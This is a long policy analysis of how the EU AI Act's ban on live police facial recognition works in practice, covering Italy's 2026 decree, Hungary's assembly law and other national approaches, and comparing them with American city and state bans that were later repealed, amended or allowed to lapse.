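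If police know that a terrorist group plans an attack at a certain time and place, but not who will carry it out, the Commission would let them search for all the members whose facial images they have. This is a sensible response to an emergency, but it stretches the words "confirm the identity". *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, goes further and treats terrorist threats as an exception to the single-target rule, although Article 5(2) contains no such exception.

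### One request from start to finish

Suppose police want to find a drug trafficker at a festival. They have his photograph, and an informant says he will be there on Saturday evening.

Police who want to use real-time remote biometric identification in public to find a drug trafficking suspect first need a national law that authorises searches for suspects and lists drug trafficking among the permitted offences. The law must also set rules for requesting, granting and supervising authorisations. A member state may make its law stricter than the Act but may not add purposes or offences. It must send the law to the Commission within 30 days of adopting it, and the Commission warns that a law not sent in time may be unenforceable in court.

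The police must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use the system. In it, they describe the technology, the source of the watchlist, how often they expect to use the system, the people it will affect and what those people can do after a mistake. They must also consider less intrusive ways of reaching the same goal. The assessment is general, so the facts about the trafficker and the festival belong in the later request to a judge.

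In a 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council postponed the detailed rules on impact assessments for high-risk systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 5(2) still requires an assessment, and the Commission had already told police to follow the detailed rules before they became binding. The amendment also lets police reuse parts of the data protection assessment they already have to write, which mainly saves paperwork.

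Next, the police register the system in the non-public section of an EU database. In an emergency, they may start the search first and register without undue delay.

The most important step is prior authorisation by a court or an independent administrative authority, whose decision must be binding. The Commission infers from a Court of Justice ruling that a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough to give it. Each use needs its own authorisation, so approval for one festival does not cover the next.

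The police must present objective evidence or clear indications that the search is necessary and proportionate. The judge also has to limit it in three ways:

- **Time:** perhaps Saturday evening, with an extension only if there is still a need.
- **Place:** the festival grounds and nearby streets, since the Commission says that the area should not normally cover a whole city.
- **People:** the trafficker, and not everyone with an outstanding warrant.

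If police receive the tip only minutes before the man arrives, they can use the urgent procedure. It lets them switch the system on without permission if getting permission first is objectively impossible, but they must request it within 24 hours. The Commission counts the 24 hours from when the system first compares a face with the database, and the system's logs should record that time.

If the judge refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete all its data and results. They must also delete the watchlist if they built it for this search. If the police challenge the refusal, a trustee may keep the data until there is a final decision. Deletion protects passers-by from later use of their data, but it cannot undo a stop or an arrest.

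Suppose instead that the judge agrees and the system reports a match. The police may not arrest the man solely because of that result. The Act's rules for high-risk systems will also require two trained people to confirm a match separately, unless this requirement is disproportionate under national or EU law. But the amendment postponed these rules to December 2027.

After the search, the police notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems. Both authorities send the Commission yearly reports, which must include the number of decisions on requests and their outcomes. The Commission then publishes combined figures without sensitive operational details. If these show that judges almost never refuse, critics will have a reason to ask whether judges approve requests too easily, though the explanation may be that police bring only strong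 cases.

### One camera in six situations

The table shows how these rules apply to a camera overlooking a town square, assuming that the country has passed a law authorising all three purposes and that the operator otherwise follows the procedure.

| Situation | Result | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
| Police have concrete signs of a terrorist attack on the square | Permitted with authorisation | Threat of a terrorist attack |
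| Police look for a kidnapped child | Permitted with authorisation | Specific victim of abduction |
| Police look for a shoplifter | Forbidden | Shoplifting is not in Annex II |
| Police search the footage the next day | Outside the ban | The search is not live |
| A shop looks for people it has barred | Outside the ban | The shop acts on its own account |
| An intelligence service looks for a foreign spy | Outside the whole Act | National security is the only purpose |

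Small changes in the facts can change what police may do. In the terror alert, they need some indication that links the threat to the square. A government assessment that an attack is likely somewhere in the country would not allow them to keep the camera running all winter. If an attack takes place, they may rely on the third purpose to follow the fleeing attacker. The Commission gives the example of an attack on a Christmas market, after which police also use cameras at the nearby railway station and at the stations where trains from there arrive.

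In an authorised search for the kidnapped child, the camera compares every passing face with the child's picture. Kidnapping is listed in Annex II, so police may also look for the kidnapper if they include this in their request. They may not add local shoplifters to the watchlist while the camera is running.

The ban does not cover a search for the shoplifter made the next day, because retrospective searches have their own, looser rules. In an example from the Commission, police want to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the authorities. The maximum sentence for this offence is six months, well below the four-year threshold. The police compare recordings from street cameras with photographs on social media, which the AI Act does not prohibit. However, the Commission questions whether the search would be strictly necessary, as data protection law requires, because the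 European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia in a similar case.

The shop cannot assume its system is legal just because the ban does not cover it, as the Dutch supermarket discovered. National law and human rights law still apply to the intelligence service, but the AI Act protects a passer-by only if the service or the police use the system for another purpose.

The ban rules out only one of the six, the search for the shoplifter. In a country without an authorising law, it would rule out three, because police also could not use the camera for the terror alert or the kidnapped child.

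### The case that the ban changes little

Critics already doubted the bans when the Act was a draft. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) classed the ban on live identification as qualified because it had exceptions for police. They most sharply criticized the harm requirement in the ban on manipulative AI, writing that a cynic might think the Commission cared more about the rhetorical value of prohibitions than their practical effect.

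Part of that criticism also applies to live identification, where each added condition leaves more conduct outside the ban, as the harm requirement did for manipulation. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also expected vendors to escape the ban on selling manipulative systems by offering general-purpose products that the buyer could adapt. Vendors of live face recognition do not need this workaround, because the ban does not cover sales.

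In *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas criticize the final text more directly. They argue that the Act's exceptions are vague and that its safeguards for real-time identification differ too little from those for retrospective searches, which the Act allows. They also fear that police could "target" people who are not formal suspects. The public cannot inspect the register of police systems, and the Act does not require police to consult outsiders for the impact assessment.

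Their best-documented objection is that the exceptions depend on national criminal law. Some member states define rape as a sexual act without consent, but others, including France when they wrote, did not include lack of consent in their definition. Police in one country might therefore be able to search for a man whose conduct would not count as rape in another. National law can also narrow the exceptions. Italy had not written the crimes that the International Criminal Court tries into its own law, so that entry in Annex II had no effect there. Italian police could still search for a war criminal suspected of murder, so this may make little difference in practice.

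A 2017 EU directive defines terrorist offences, as the Commission's guidelines note, so Giannini and Tas overstate when they write that none of the 16 offences in Annex II has a common European definition. Even with common definitions, countries could set different penalties. A government that punishes an environmental crime with up to three years in prison could bring it within the exception by raising the maximum to four. It could not do the same for shoplifting, because Annex II is a closed list that does not include it.

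They also worry that the Act might let police process biometric data where national law had not properly regulated this. The requirement for a national authorising law largely resolves this concern, as they partly concede.

### The case that the limits are real

The Future of Privacy Forum calls the limits "a feature, not a bug". It agrees that national differences could be large, but concludes that the requirements for a national law, an impact assessment and separate authorisation of each use together leave very little room for live identification.

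This reply is strong because it covers what police would most often want to do. On the Commission's reading, a force may not go out every weekend with a van, a camera and a list of several hundred wanted people, even if everyone on the list is wanted for a crime in Annex II, because it has no particular reason to expect any of them to be there. This also answers part of Patrick Breyer's objection that somebody is always wanted on a warrant, since a warrant alone does not justify a search. But a lawful search still scans everyone who passes.

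Critics are right that the ban does not cover large areas, including sales, recordings, private operators and national security. Where it applies, its limits are strict as long as courts accept the Commission's view of what counts as a targeted search. Police could argue that everyone on a watchlist of 500 named suspects is a specifically targeted individual. If the Court of Justice agreed, each deployment would still need authorisation, but the exception could cover much of the routine scanning that the Commission now considers illegal.

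## National laws that put the exceptions to use

In almost every EU country, police may not use live identification at all until the country passes a law authorising it. The country may allow all three exceptions or only one, such as the search for missing people, and may add its own conditions.

Under this arrangement, whoever wants the cameras must get a national law passed. In every country without such a law, police are in effect subject to the total ban that the European Parliament voted for in June 2023. That ban is less secure than it would have been in the Act, because a national majority can end it at any time, and a shocking crime may quickly produce that majority.

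One can reasonably argue for leaving the choice to each country, because policing is mainly a national task and voters who trust their police may want to allow more than voters who remember a secret police. But people's protection then changes when they cross a border, and campaigners who lost the argument in Brussels have to make it again in each country.

The requirement also depends on governments acknowledging that their police use live identification. Italy did so and passed a law authorising it in 2026. Hungary instead widened an older law on face searches.

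### Ireland and Denmark

Ireland and Denmark have special positions in EU justice and policing law, which they negotiated long before the AI Act.

Denmark stays out of most EU law on policing and criminal justice. According to the Act's preamble, the ban on live identification, the conditions for its exceptions and the rule on retrospective searches by police do not bind Denmark in those areas. The Danish parliament could therefore let police use live identification for burglary, which the exceptions do not allow any other government to do.

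Ireland's exemption from the same rules is narrower, applying only where Ireland has also stayed out of the EU rules on the kind of police or judicial cooperation concerned. This test suits cross-border cooperation, such as exchanging data with a foreign police force, but is hard to apply to an Irish officer looking for an Irish suspect in Dublin.

Both countries must still follow the parts of the Act that rest on the EU's powers over the single market, including the ban on scraping facial images from the internet. The European Convention on Human Rights also binds them. The exemptions come from the treaties, so they limited the Act from the start and were not concessions that either government won during its negotiation.

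### Italy's moratorium and its police exception

Italy restricted face recognition before the AI Act existed. In spring 2021 its data protection authority, the Garante, rejected an Interior Ministry system called SARI Real Time, which would have compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of up to 10,000 people. The Garante found that no Italian law provided for such a system and warned that it could lead to surveillance of everyone.

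Later that year parliament suspended the installation and use of face recognition cameras in public places by both public bodies and private operators. The moratorium was to last until a law regulated such cameras, or until the end of 2023 at the latest. Parliament later extended it to the end of 2025, and a further extension in early 2026 moved the date to 31 December 2027.

The moratorium still allowed police to use face recognition to prevent and prosecute crime if the Garante gave a favourable opinion, and courts and prosecutors acting in their judicial role did not need one. In practice, it mainly stopped town councils and private operators such as shops.

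From February 2025, Italian police needed more than a favourable opinion from the Garante, the country's data protection authority, to use live biometric identification. The AI Act also requires a national law that authorises the search.

### How the Italian decree came about

Italy's general law on artificial intelligence, Law 132 of September 2025, delegated the police rules to the government. Ministers sent their draft, the Italian government's *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), to parliament on 24 June 2026. Parliament gives an opinion on such drafts, but ministers adopt the final text, so members of parliament never voted on the detailed rules as they would have on an ordinary bill.

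The Garante approved the draft on 14 July, subject to conditions. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition*, the Garante objected to a clause in Article 8, on live identification, that let police keep some data after an unauthorised search.

The other dispute concerned Article 10, on existing security cameras. Magenta (2026) explains in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition* that the draft let police collect the biometric data of people passing through sensitive places, such as squares and stadiums, and store it for seven days. If someone committed a crime there, police could use the stored data to identify suspects.

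The government replied that collection and recognition were separate stages, and that biometric processing would begin only after an offence. The Garante wanted this stated explicitly in the decree. It also thought the description of the places was too broad and saw a risk of mass surveillance.

Further problems came up at a parliamentary hearing in July. One memorandum, *Osservazioni e raccomandazioni in materia di utilizzo di intelligenza artificiale* (2026), discussed the urgent procedure, which police could start orally, and the overlap between Article 8 and a new article in the code of criminal procedure. It also questioned whether parliament's delegation to the government was constitutional.

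Asked about Italy on 30 July, a European Commission spokesperson said that the AI Act prohibits live identification in public spaces apart from strictly limited exceptions, and called this "a clear prohibition" (Euronews, *Riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). Opposition parties protested outside the prime minister's office against an Italian "Big Brother". Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had co-led its work on the Act, announced an urgent question to the Commission.

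The Commission's warning was a remark at a daily press briefing and started no legal proceedings. It concerned live identification, where the draft mostly repeated the Act's exceptions, as Magenta notes. But the disputed article, Article 10, dealt with the mass collection of faces for later searches, and the ban does not cover such searches.

According to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026), two parties in Italy's governing coalition, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, quarrelled for a week over a decree on facial recognition. On 4 August, ministers approved a revised text that ruled out biometric processing before an offence had been committed.

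The Garante had asked for that change two weeks before the Commission commented, so it probably deserves more credit than it got in the headlines. Public pressure from Brussels and the quarrel in the coalition may explain why ministers conceded this point but left the Garante's objection to Article 8 largely unanswered.

The official gazette published Legislative Decree 160/2026 on 15 September, and the decree took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026).

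### Who may search, and for how long

The decree uses all three of the Act's exceptions. Article 8 covers preventing specific threats and searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, while separate rules cover suspects. According to the summary of the published decree in Studio Cataldi's *IA*, police may verify the identity of people, or locate them, if there is sufficient evidence against them for crimes on the European list, and may look for fugitives in certain cases.

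The published decree requires permission from a judicial authority. Il Sole 24 Ore describes the Article 8 procedure in the text that ministers approved on 4 August. A provincial police chief, a provincial commander of the Carabinieri or the finance police, or the head of a central police service submits the request, and the chief public prosecutor of the district capital decides whether to grant it.

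The permission must name the people police are looking for and define the area. It covers a particular event or as long as strictly necessary, up to 15 days, and the prosecutor can extend it by another 15 days with a reasoned decision. Police may compare faces only with a database built for that purpose. They may not build it from images scraped in bulk from the internet, and they must delete it when the permission ends, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026).

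At a station used by 100,000 people a day, a search for one missing man that ran for the full 30 days would involve about three million scans. The AI Act sets no time limit, so Italy added its own, but prosecutors will have to treat 15 days as a maximum and not as the usual length if the search is to stay strictly necessary.

In urgent cases, Italian police may switch the system on once they have told the prosecutor, even orally. They then have 24 hours to request permission, and the prosecutor has another 24 hours to decide. The system could therefore run for two days before anyone outside the police approves it. The Act also gives police 24 hours to make the request but sets no deadline for the decision, so the Italian rule is more precise here too.

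The weakest part of the procedure is that a prosecutor grants the permission. Il Post points out that elsewhere in Italian criminal procedure, a judge for preliminary investigations grants permissions of this kind, while the prosecutor represents one side of the case. Under the Commission's interpretation of the AI Act, a prosecutor who supervises the investigation is not independent enough.

The government could point out that Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, do not take orders from ministers, and already approve wiretaps meant to prevent crimes. A search for a lost child may also involve no investigation for the prosecutor to supervise. This is a good answer in the case of a lost child, but it is weak for a suspected terrorist because the same prosecutor's office may later put that person on trial.

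Deputy justice minister Francesco Paolo Sisto said control would be divided between prosecutors and judges, but did not explain how. Il Giornale presented this as a double check by both. Under the reported procedure for Article 8, the prosecutor alone decides, so the judge's role is more likely to be in criminal investigations.

### Data held on "another legal basis"

If police search without permission, or without meeting the conditions, the text of 4 August requires them to stop at once, delete all the data and results, and not use the results. It makes an exception for data "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". It explains this phrase only by referring to the 2018 decree on data protection in police work.

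Some exception of this kind makes sense. Suppose a city lawfully installs cameras to deter theft, and police run an unauthorised face recognition search on them. If the same cameras film a stabbing, few people would want the police to delete that footage because of the unauthorised search.

The clause does not separate the recording from what the software derived from it. On a narrow reading, police may keep the ordinary recording but not the templates, matches or names. On a broad reading, they could also keep a match if they found a general police power to justify it, and an unauthorised search would then have few consequences. The AI Act requires police to delete all data, results and outputs if a judge or authority refuses permission, which supports the narrow reading.

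The Garante had warned in Opinion 531 that a vaguely described legal basis would substantially weaken the safeguards. It wanted the law to define the cases in which police may keep data. Il Sole 24 Ore found no such definition in the text of 4 August and reported that this question was one reason for the delay in publishing the decree.

### Seven days of faces from stadiums and squares

Article 10 affects more people than Article 8 because it applies before police are looking for anyone. At places and events with particular public order and security needs, police may keep images of people's faces for seven days. According to Studio Cataldi, they may also link those images to the identity data people give when getting a ticket. They may use face recognition only after an offence, and the system automatically deletes the data after the seven days.

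The draft would have let police store biometric data on everyone at a match. The text as revised in August 2026 has them store photographs instead, which software may turn into biometric templates only if there is an offence to investigate. The change relies on EU data protection law, under which a photograph of a face becomes biometric data only when software processes it to identify someone.

This is a real legal limit, because after a peaceful match nobody's face should go through the software. After an offence, the limit makes less practical difference, because a computer can quickly turn pictures of everyone in the stadium into templates. The link to ticket data also makes the later search much easier, since police do not need to have the offender in a criminal database if everyone in the stadium has in effect provided a name and a face at the gate.

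Il Giornale describes the purpose as confirming the identity of someone already under suspicion, not searching huge archives for a suspect. How much this excludes depends on who counts as under suspicion. If an unknown man filmed throwing a flare counts, the provision permits searching the ticket holders for his name.

The AI Act's ban could still apply to such a search, depending on when police run it. If the man throws the flare in the first half and police run the search at half-time, while he is still in his seat, the search looks live by the Commission's rule of thumb. It would then need permission under the rules on live identification, but throwing a flare is not on the Act's list of crimes that can justify a live search. The ban does not apply if police wait until the next morning.

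### The moratorium after the decree

The decree regulates the police, whom the moratorium had already partly exempted, so the two overlap less than their shared subject suggests. The moratorium still applies to town councils and private operators, because the decree makes no exception for them. A supermarket in Milan that wanted to scan its customers for known shoplifters would still have to wait until the end of 2027.

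The moratorium appears to still apply to shops, though a company might argue that it has ended, since parliament wrote in 2021 that it would last only until a law regulated the matter. A decree on police work does not regulate face recognition in shops, and the extension of the moratorium in early 2026, months after parliament ordered the police rules, suggests that parliament expected both to apply.

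Italian police have had the legal power to use live identification since 30 September. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) overstated the change the next day, because the law does not itself put cameras into operation. Police still need an impact assessment, a registered system and a prosecutor's permission for each search. No authorised live search seems to have been made public so far. The yearly reports required by the AI Act should eventually show how many requests prosecutors received and refused.

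### Hungary's law on assemblies

On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament, where Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally held a large majority, made it an offence to hold or attend an assembly that breaks the country's ban on showing homosexuality to minors. The obvious target was Budapest Pride, the annual march for the rights of gay, lesbian and transgender people. Participants risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500.

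From 15 April 2025, the same law let police use face recognition for all petty offences, including attending a banned march. Before then, they could use it only for crimes and the more serious petty offences. Hungary's forensic institute compared pictures from police with a central database of facial templates, which the country had kept since 2015 and made largely from the photographs in identity documents.

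Because the database covers most adults, searching it with almost any clear picture may produce a name. Police can therefore start with a crowd and find out who was in it, whereas a watchlist search finds only the few people they already want.

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and several European campaign groups argued that this broke the AI Act. They said identification is live if police take pictures from cameras at a march and the institute's software returns names almost immediately, even though an officer has to send the pictures first. The Act's preamble supports their principle. It counts near-live material as live and says that short delays must not be used to get around the rules.

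If the search is live, the Hungarian law fails the Act's conditions. Attending a march is not on the list of 16 crimes, it is punishable by a fine, whereas the Act requires a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison, and the 2025 law did not require a court's permission for each use. A national law authorising such searches could not fix this, because countries may not add offences to the list.

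The argument that the Hungarian law breaks the ban is weaker if police collect the pictures during the march and send them to the institute the following week. By then the people in them have gone home, so the search is retrospective under the Commission's rule of thumb. The law's wording allows both immediate and delayed searches, so whether it breaks the ban depends on how police use it, which outsiders can hardly observe.

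Live and retrospective searches have much the same effect on someone deciding whether to march, because a fine that arrives a month later costs as much as one an officer hands over on the spot. The Act's distinction between them makes sense for a kidnapping, where police need the answer at once, but it gives little protection to demonstrators.

Fear of the cameras did not prevent a large turnout at Budapest Pride in 2025. Police banned the march, but the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, declared it a municipal event, and well over 100,000 people marched on 28 June, many more than in earlier years. Police announced in July that they would not act against the participants. The turnout does not show that the threat was harmless, because a crowd of that size protects its members in a way that a small march in a provincial town cannot, and the ban itself had drawn many people who might otherwise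 have stayed at home.

The authorities turned to the organisers instead. Prosecutors could identify Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, without face recognition. In January 2026 they charged him with organising a banned assembly and asked for a fine without a trial.

### What other countries have done

The table shows the steps countries had taken by the dates given. Several governments were still drafting rules, so entries may now be out of date.

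| Country | Live identification by police | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Law passed, for all three purposes | In force 30 September 2026 |
| Germany | No federal authorising law; the state of Hesse passed its own | Hesse: December 2024; federal position: 2025 |
| Sweden | Government proposal for an authorising law | 2025 |
| France | No authorising law; the Senate passed a bill for a trial, which the National Assembly had not adopted | Senate vote: June 2023; position: 2025 |
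| Netherlands | No authorising law | 2025 |
| Hungary | No authorising law; wider use of face searches for petty offences | In force 15 April 2025 |
| Ireland | No authorising law; draft bill on retrospective searches only | December 2023 |
| Denmark | The Act's ban does not bind its police | Since the Act took effect |

Germany's 16 states run most of the country's police and can write the authorising law themselves. Hesse did so, and in July 2025 police began to use live identification in the district around Frankfurt's main station. They may look for missing people, for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and for people who pose a terrorist threat. A judge has to approve the search, so Hesse's procedure is stricter than Italy's on the point that most worries Italian critics.

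Germany's federal parliament can decide what the federal police may do, but each state can allow its own force to use the exceptions. A passenger may therefore have more protection at one German station than at another.

France also showed restraint, although its government had fought hard for wide exceptions. Its 2023 law on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial of software that looks for suspicious events in camera footage, but expressly excluded face recognition. A month later, the Senate voted for a separate trial of biometric identification. Without the National Assembly's agreement, the vote had no legal effect, and French police could not use the exceptions their government had won in Brussels.

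Police in the Netherlands also cannot use live identification because no law authorises it, though they can search recorded images. Neither country had to pass a new ban to prevent live identification, so it is hard to tell from outside whether a government has decided against it or has merely not found the time to draft a law.

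## American bans that were repealed, amended or left to expire

Congress had passed no law on police use of face recognition by January 2025, according to *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (Laperruque, 2025). American police may therefore use it unless a state or city forbids them to, whereas police in most EU countries need a law authorising live identification. A council that has banned face recognition can repeal the ban with another ordinary vote.

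New Orleans amended its ban, Virginia replaced its own and California let its ban expire. These are the best-known examples of places that gave up their bans. Most of the other local bans appear to have survived.

### What the bans covered

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to ban police use of facial recognition. Many others followed in 2020, when protests over a Minneapolis police officer's killing of George Floyd drew attention to police surveillance. Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police* counts roughly 18 cities with bans by the end of 2020, five more municipalities in 2021, and no new bans in 2022 or 2023.

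The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, compared 17 of the local bans about three years after San Francisco's. The bans typically stopped city departments, including the police, from acquiring or using face recognition. Many copied Boston's broad definition, which covers identification, verification and any other automated way of getting information from a face. These bans applied to searches of recorded images, which the EU's AI Act allows, as well as to live searches.

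City bans on facial recognition covered only some of its users. A city can give orders to its own police but not to the FBI or the state police, who could go on using the technology in the same streets. Businesses usually could too. As of July 2021, only Portland, Oregon, and Baltimore had restricted private use, according to *Most State Legislatures Have Rejected Bans and Severe Restrictions on Facial Recognition* (2021), a survey by the Security Industry Association, a trade body for security companies.

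Most of the exemptions that EFF lists are minor. Some cities let staff unlock work phones with their faces, or let software find and blur faces in a video before the city releases it. Five of the 17 also let police use a match that someone else obtained, if they were investigating a specific crime. None of the listed exemptions lets police run their own search for a murderer, so a police chief who wanted to do that had to ask the council to change the ban.

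### New Orleans

New Orleans passed its ban in December 2020, a month after the local news site The Lens revealed that police had used face recognition despite years of denials. Detectives had sent pictures to a state centre that ran the searches. The police superintendent, Shaun Ferguson, said he had not known his department had access to the technology. The council voted 6 to 1, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020).

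The ordinance also banned predictive policing, software that tracks people by features such as clothing, and devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls. The ordinance was already a compromise. Its first draft would have put the city's whole surveillance system under council oversight, but the council removed that provision at the police's request.

Ferguson had asked the council to wait until his department had written a policy, and The Lens reported that he wanted the ban reversed from the moment it passed. In February 2022 the mayor, LaToya Cantrell, publicly backed him. Councilman Eugene Green then introduced a draft that would have let police request a search from an outside agency for any crime. He withdrew it in June and introduced a shorter one in July.

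Myers reports in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban* that the council passed the shorter version by 4 votes to 2 on 21 July 2022. The Lens later gave the result as 5 to 2, but that would have required all seven members, and Helena Moreno was at home with COVID symptoms. Police may now request a search when investigating any of 39 violent crimes, including murder, rape and stalking. They still may not run the software themselves, and the bans on predictive policing and on tracking people by their features stayed in place.

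The New Orleans council never adopted a requirement that police get a judge's permission for a facial recognition search, although Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* reported that they needed it. An amendment that included the requirement failed on 21 July because Moreno was not there to vote for it. She and two colleagues tried again two weeks later, but the judges of the criminal court objected that nobody had explained to them how the technology worked or how police would use it.

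The council removed the judges' role from the proposal and passed the rest on 4 August by 6 votes to 0, as The Lens' *Council passes ‘guardrails’ ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022) describes. Police must report their face recognition requests every quarter and may not use the technology to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults.

Approval therefore comes from inside the police. The New Orleans Police Department's draft rules, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations* (2022), require written permission from a lieutenant or higher-ranking officer. Except in an emergency, the investigator must also swear that all other reasonable means of identification have failed. Approval by a lieutenant is a weaker check than approval by a judge, as in the German state of Hesse, or even by a prosecutor, as in Italy, because a lieutenant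 answers for the same unsolved cases as the detective who makes the request.

Green and a colleague, Oliver Thomas, tried to loosen the ban much further in 2025, after The Washington Post revealed that a private camera network had been sending officers live alerts. Their proposal would have authorised live identification to find missing people and to investigate 49 crimes. The list ran from murder to purse snatching (French, 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*).

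The earlier debate had been about crime and privacy, but the main objection now concerned immigration enforcement. A new Louisiana law made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests from federal immigration agents. Critics expected it to override the proposal's ban on using its data for immigration enforcement. The council postponed the vote several times, and Thomas withdrew the proposal in August 2025. According to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025), his spokesperson said the proposal needed further study, including of the state law.

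New Orleans law allowed face recognition only for retrospective searches in serious crimes, but police may have gone further. In *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, Stanley (2026) cites emails suggesting that officers still used the private network in November 2025.

### Virginia

In 2021, no Virginia legislator voted against the state's ban on police use of facial recognition. Its sponsor, Lashrecse Aird, drafted it after a newspaper found that gang detectives in Norfolk had been using a Clearview AI app without city leaders' knowledge. The level of support surprised even Aird, according to PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*, and police barely resisted.

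From 1 July 2021, local and campus police in Virginia could not buy or use face recognition unless a state law expressly authorised it and gave the department exclusive control over the system. EPIC pointed out in *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) that the requirement for exclusive control ruled out Clearview and other commercial services. The ban did not apply to the state police.

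Virginia's legislature passed a replacement the following March. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that several lawmakers had seen the ban as temporary, to give them time to study the technology. That fits the ban's text, which invited a later law. The new bill divided the legislature far more than the ban had. It got 54 votes in the 100-member House of Delegates and 27 in the 40-member Senate, according to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022).

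The new law lists 14 permitted purposes, including identifying suspects, witnesses, victims and the dead. An operator who runs a search for any other purpose commits a misdemeanour. Police may not rely on a match to obtain a warrant or follow an identified person through public places in real time.

The law also requires a program to find the right person at least 98% of the time on at least one relevant set of images in NIST's tests, and its performance may vary only minimally by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. Some news reports described this as a maximum error rate of 2% for every group, which is stricter than the text. The 98% refers only to true positives, and the law sets no numerical limit on false matches. The main protection against wrongful arrests is the rule on warrants.

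Police then made almost no use of face recognition, although the law now allowed it. The law required them to publish their searches, and the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported any for 2023 or 2024. When the agency surveyed local and campus departments to find out why, 151 of the 154 that gave usable answers said they had not used face recognition.

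Three departments said they had, although they had not reported it. Two were protecting open investigations, as the law allows, and the third did not know it had to report. Nobody checked the departments' answers, but the reasons they gave are plausible. Of the 132 departments that had never looked into the technology, 67 said they lacked the money, 57 said they had never thought of it, and only a few blamed the paperwork.

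The permission also had a sunset clause, set for 1 July 2026, which got much less attention than the repeal. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, as displayed on 17 July 2026, lists the 2021 ban on campus police as the version in effect from 1 July and records no amendment after 2022. The 2022 act also changed the rules for local police, so the ban on local police has probably returned too, unless the legislature passed an extension that the online code did not yet show.

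The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, which covers the state police, has the same end date. The 2021 ban never applied to the state police, so if the permission expired, they would no longer be subject to the accuracy test or the reporting duty, and no ban would replace those rules.

### California

California's ban was the narrowest of the three. According to Sherley (2024), in *Consumer Privacy and Facial Recognition Technology*, it applied only to face recognition used with cameras that officers wear or carry, though it covered searches that police asked others to run as well as those they ran themselves. Police could still run face recognition on a picture from a shop's security camera.

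The law took effect in January 2020 and was set to last three years. Metz reports in *First, they banned facial recognition. Now they're not so sure* that a 2022 attempt to make it permanent failed in the state senate. The ban expired in January 2023.

The ban's supporters then split. Phil Ting, a Democratic member of California's state assembly who had worked with the ACLU on the original law, proposed a bill allowing police to use face recognition. The ACLU rejected it and backed a rival bill to ban the technology in body cameras through 2034 (Biometric Update, *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*). Another bill on police use was before the legislature in February 2024. Laperruque reports that by January 2025 California had neither renewed the ban nor replaced it with other rules.

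Ting's change of position is understandable, because rules for all police searches might protect more people than a ban limited to one type of camera. But neither approach won a majority, so the sunset clause ended California's ban and no broader rules replaced it. In Virginia, by contrast, the time limit applied to the permission, so inaction seems to have brought a ban back.

### San Francisco and Vermont

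San Francisco had to amend its facial recognition ban within months because the ordinance forbade city departments to possess the technology, and employees carried iPhones that unlock by recognising their owner's face. In late 2019 the Board of Supervisors allowed departments to keep these devices if they needed them for other reasons, but staff still had to unlock them with a passcode. The amendment fixed careless wording and gave police no new way to identify anyone.

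In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which lets police try out new surveillance technology for up to a year without a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors. The measure loosened the oversight law that contains the city's face recognition ban, but it did not repeal the ban itself.

Vermont banned police use of face recognition in 2020 and told a state council to study whether police needed it. In May 2021 the legislature added an exception for investigations into the sexual exploitation of children. According to the Security Industry Association, the ban had covered software that investigators use to sort digital evidence in such cases.

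The Vermont exception narrows the ban by permitting identification that the original law prohibited, but it is among the easiest exceptions to defend. An investigator with thousands of seized images may be looking for a child whom nobody has reported missing, and the search does not require a camera in a public place.

### Why legislators changed their minds

Politicians and reporters most often gave rising crime as the explanation, and in New Orleans the timing supports it. The council adopted its ban when murders were at their lowest in decades. In the first half of 2022 the city had 145 murders, more per head than any other American city. Homicide reports over two years had risen by 67% from the previous two (Dave, 2022, *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*).

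But homicide also rose in much of the rest of the country in those years, and most cities with bans kept them, so crime alone does not explain why New Orleans loosened its ban. The police there had been asking for a reversal since the day the council adopted the ban, and they had a plan ready when the public became alarmed. An election had also replaced five of the seven council members. Of the four who voted to loosen the ban, only Joe Giarrusso had sat on the council that adopted it.

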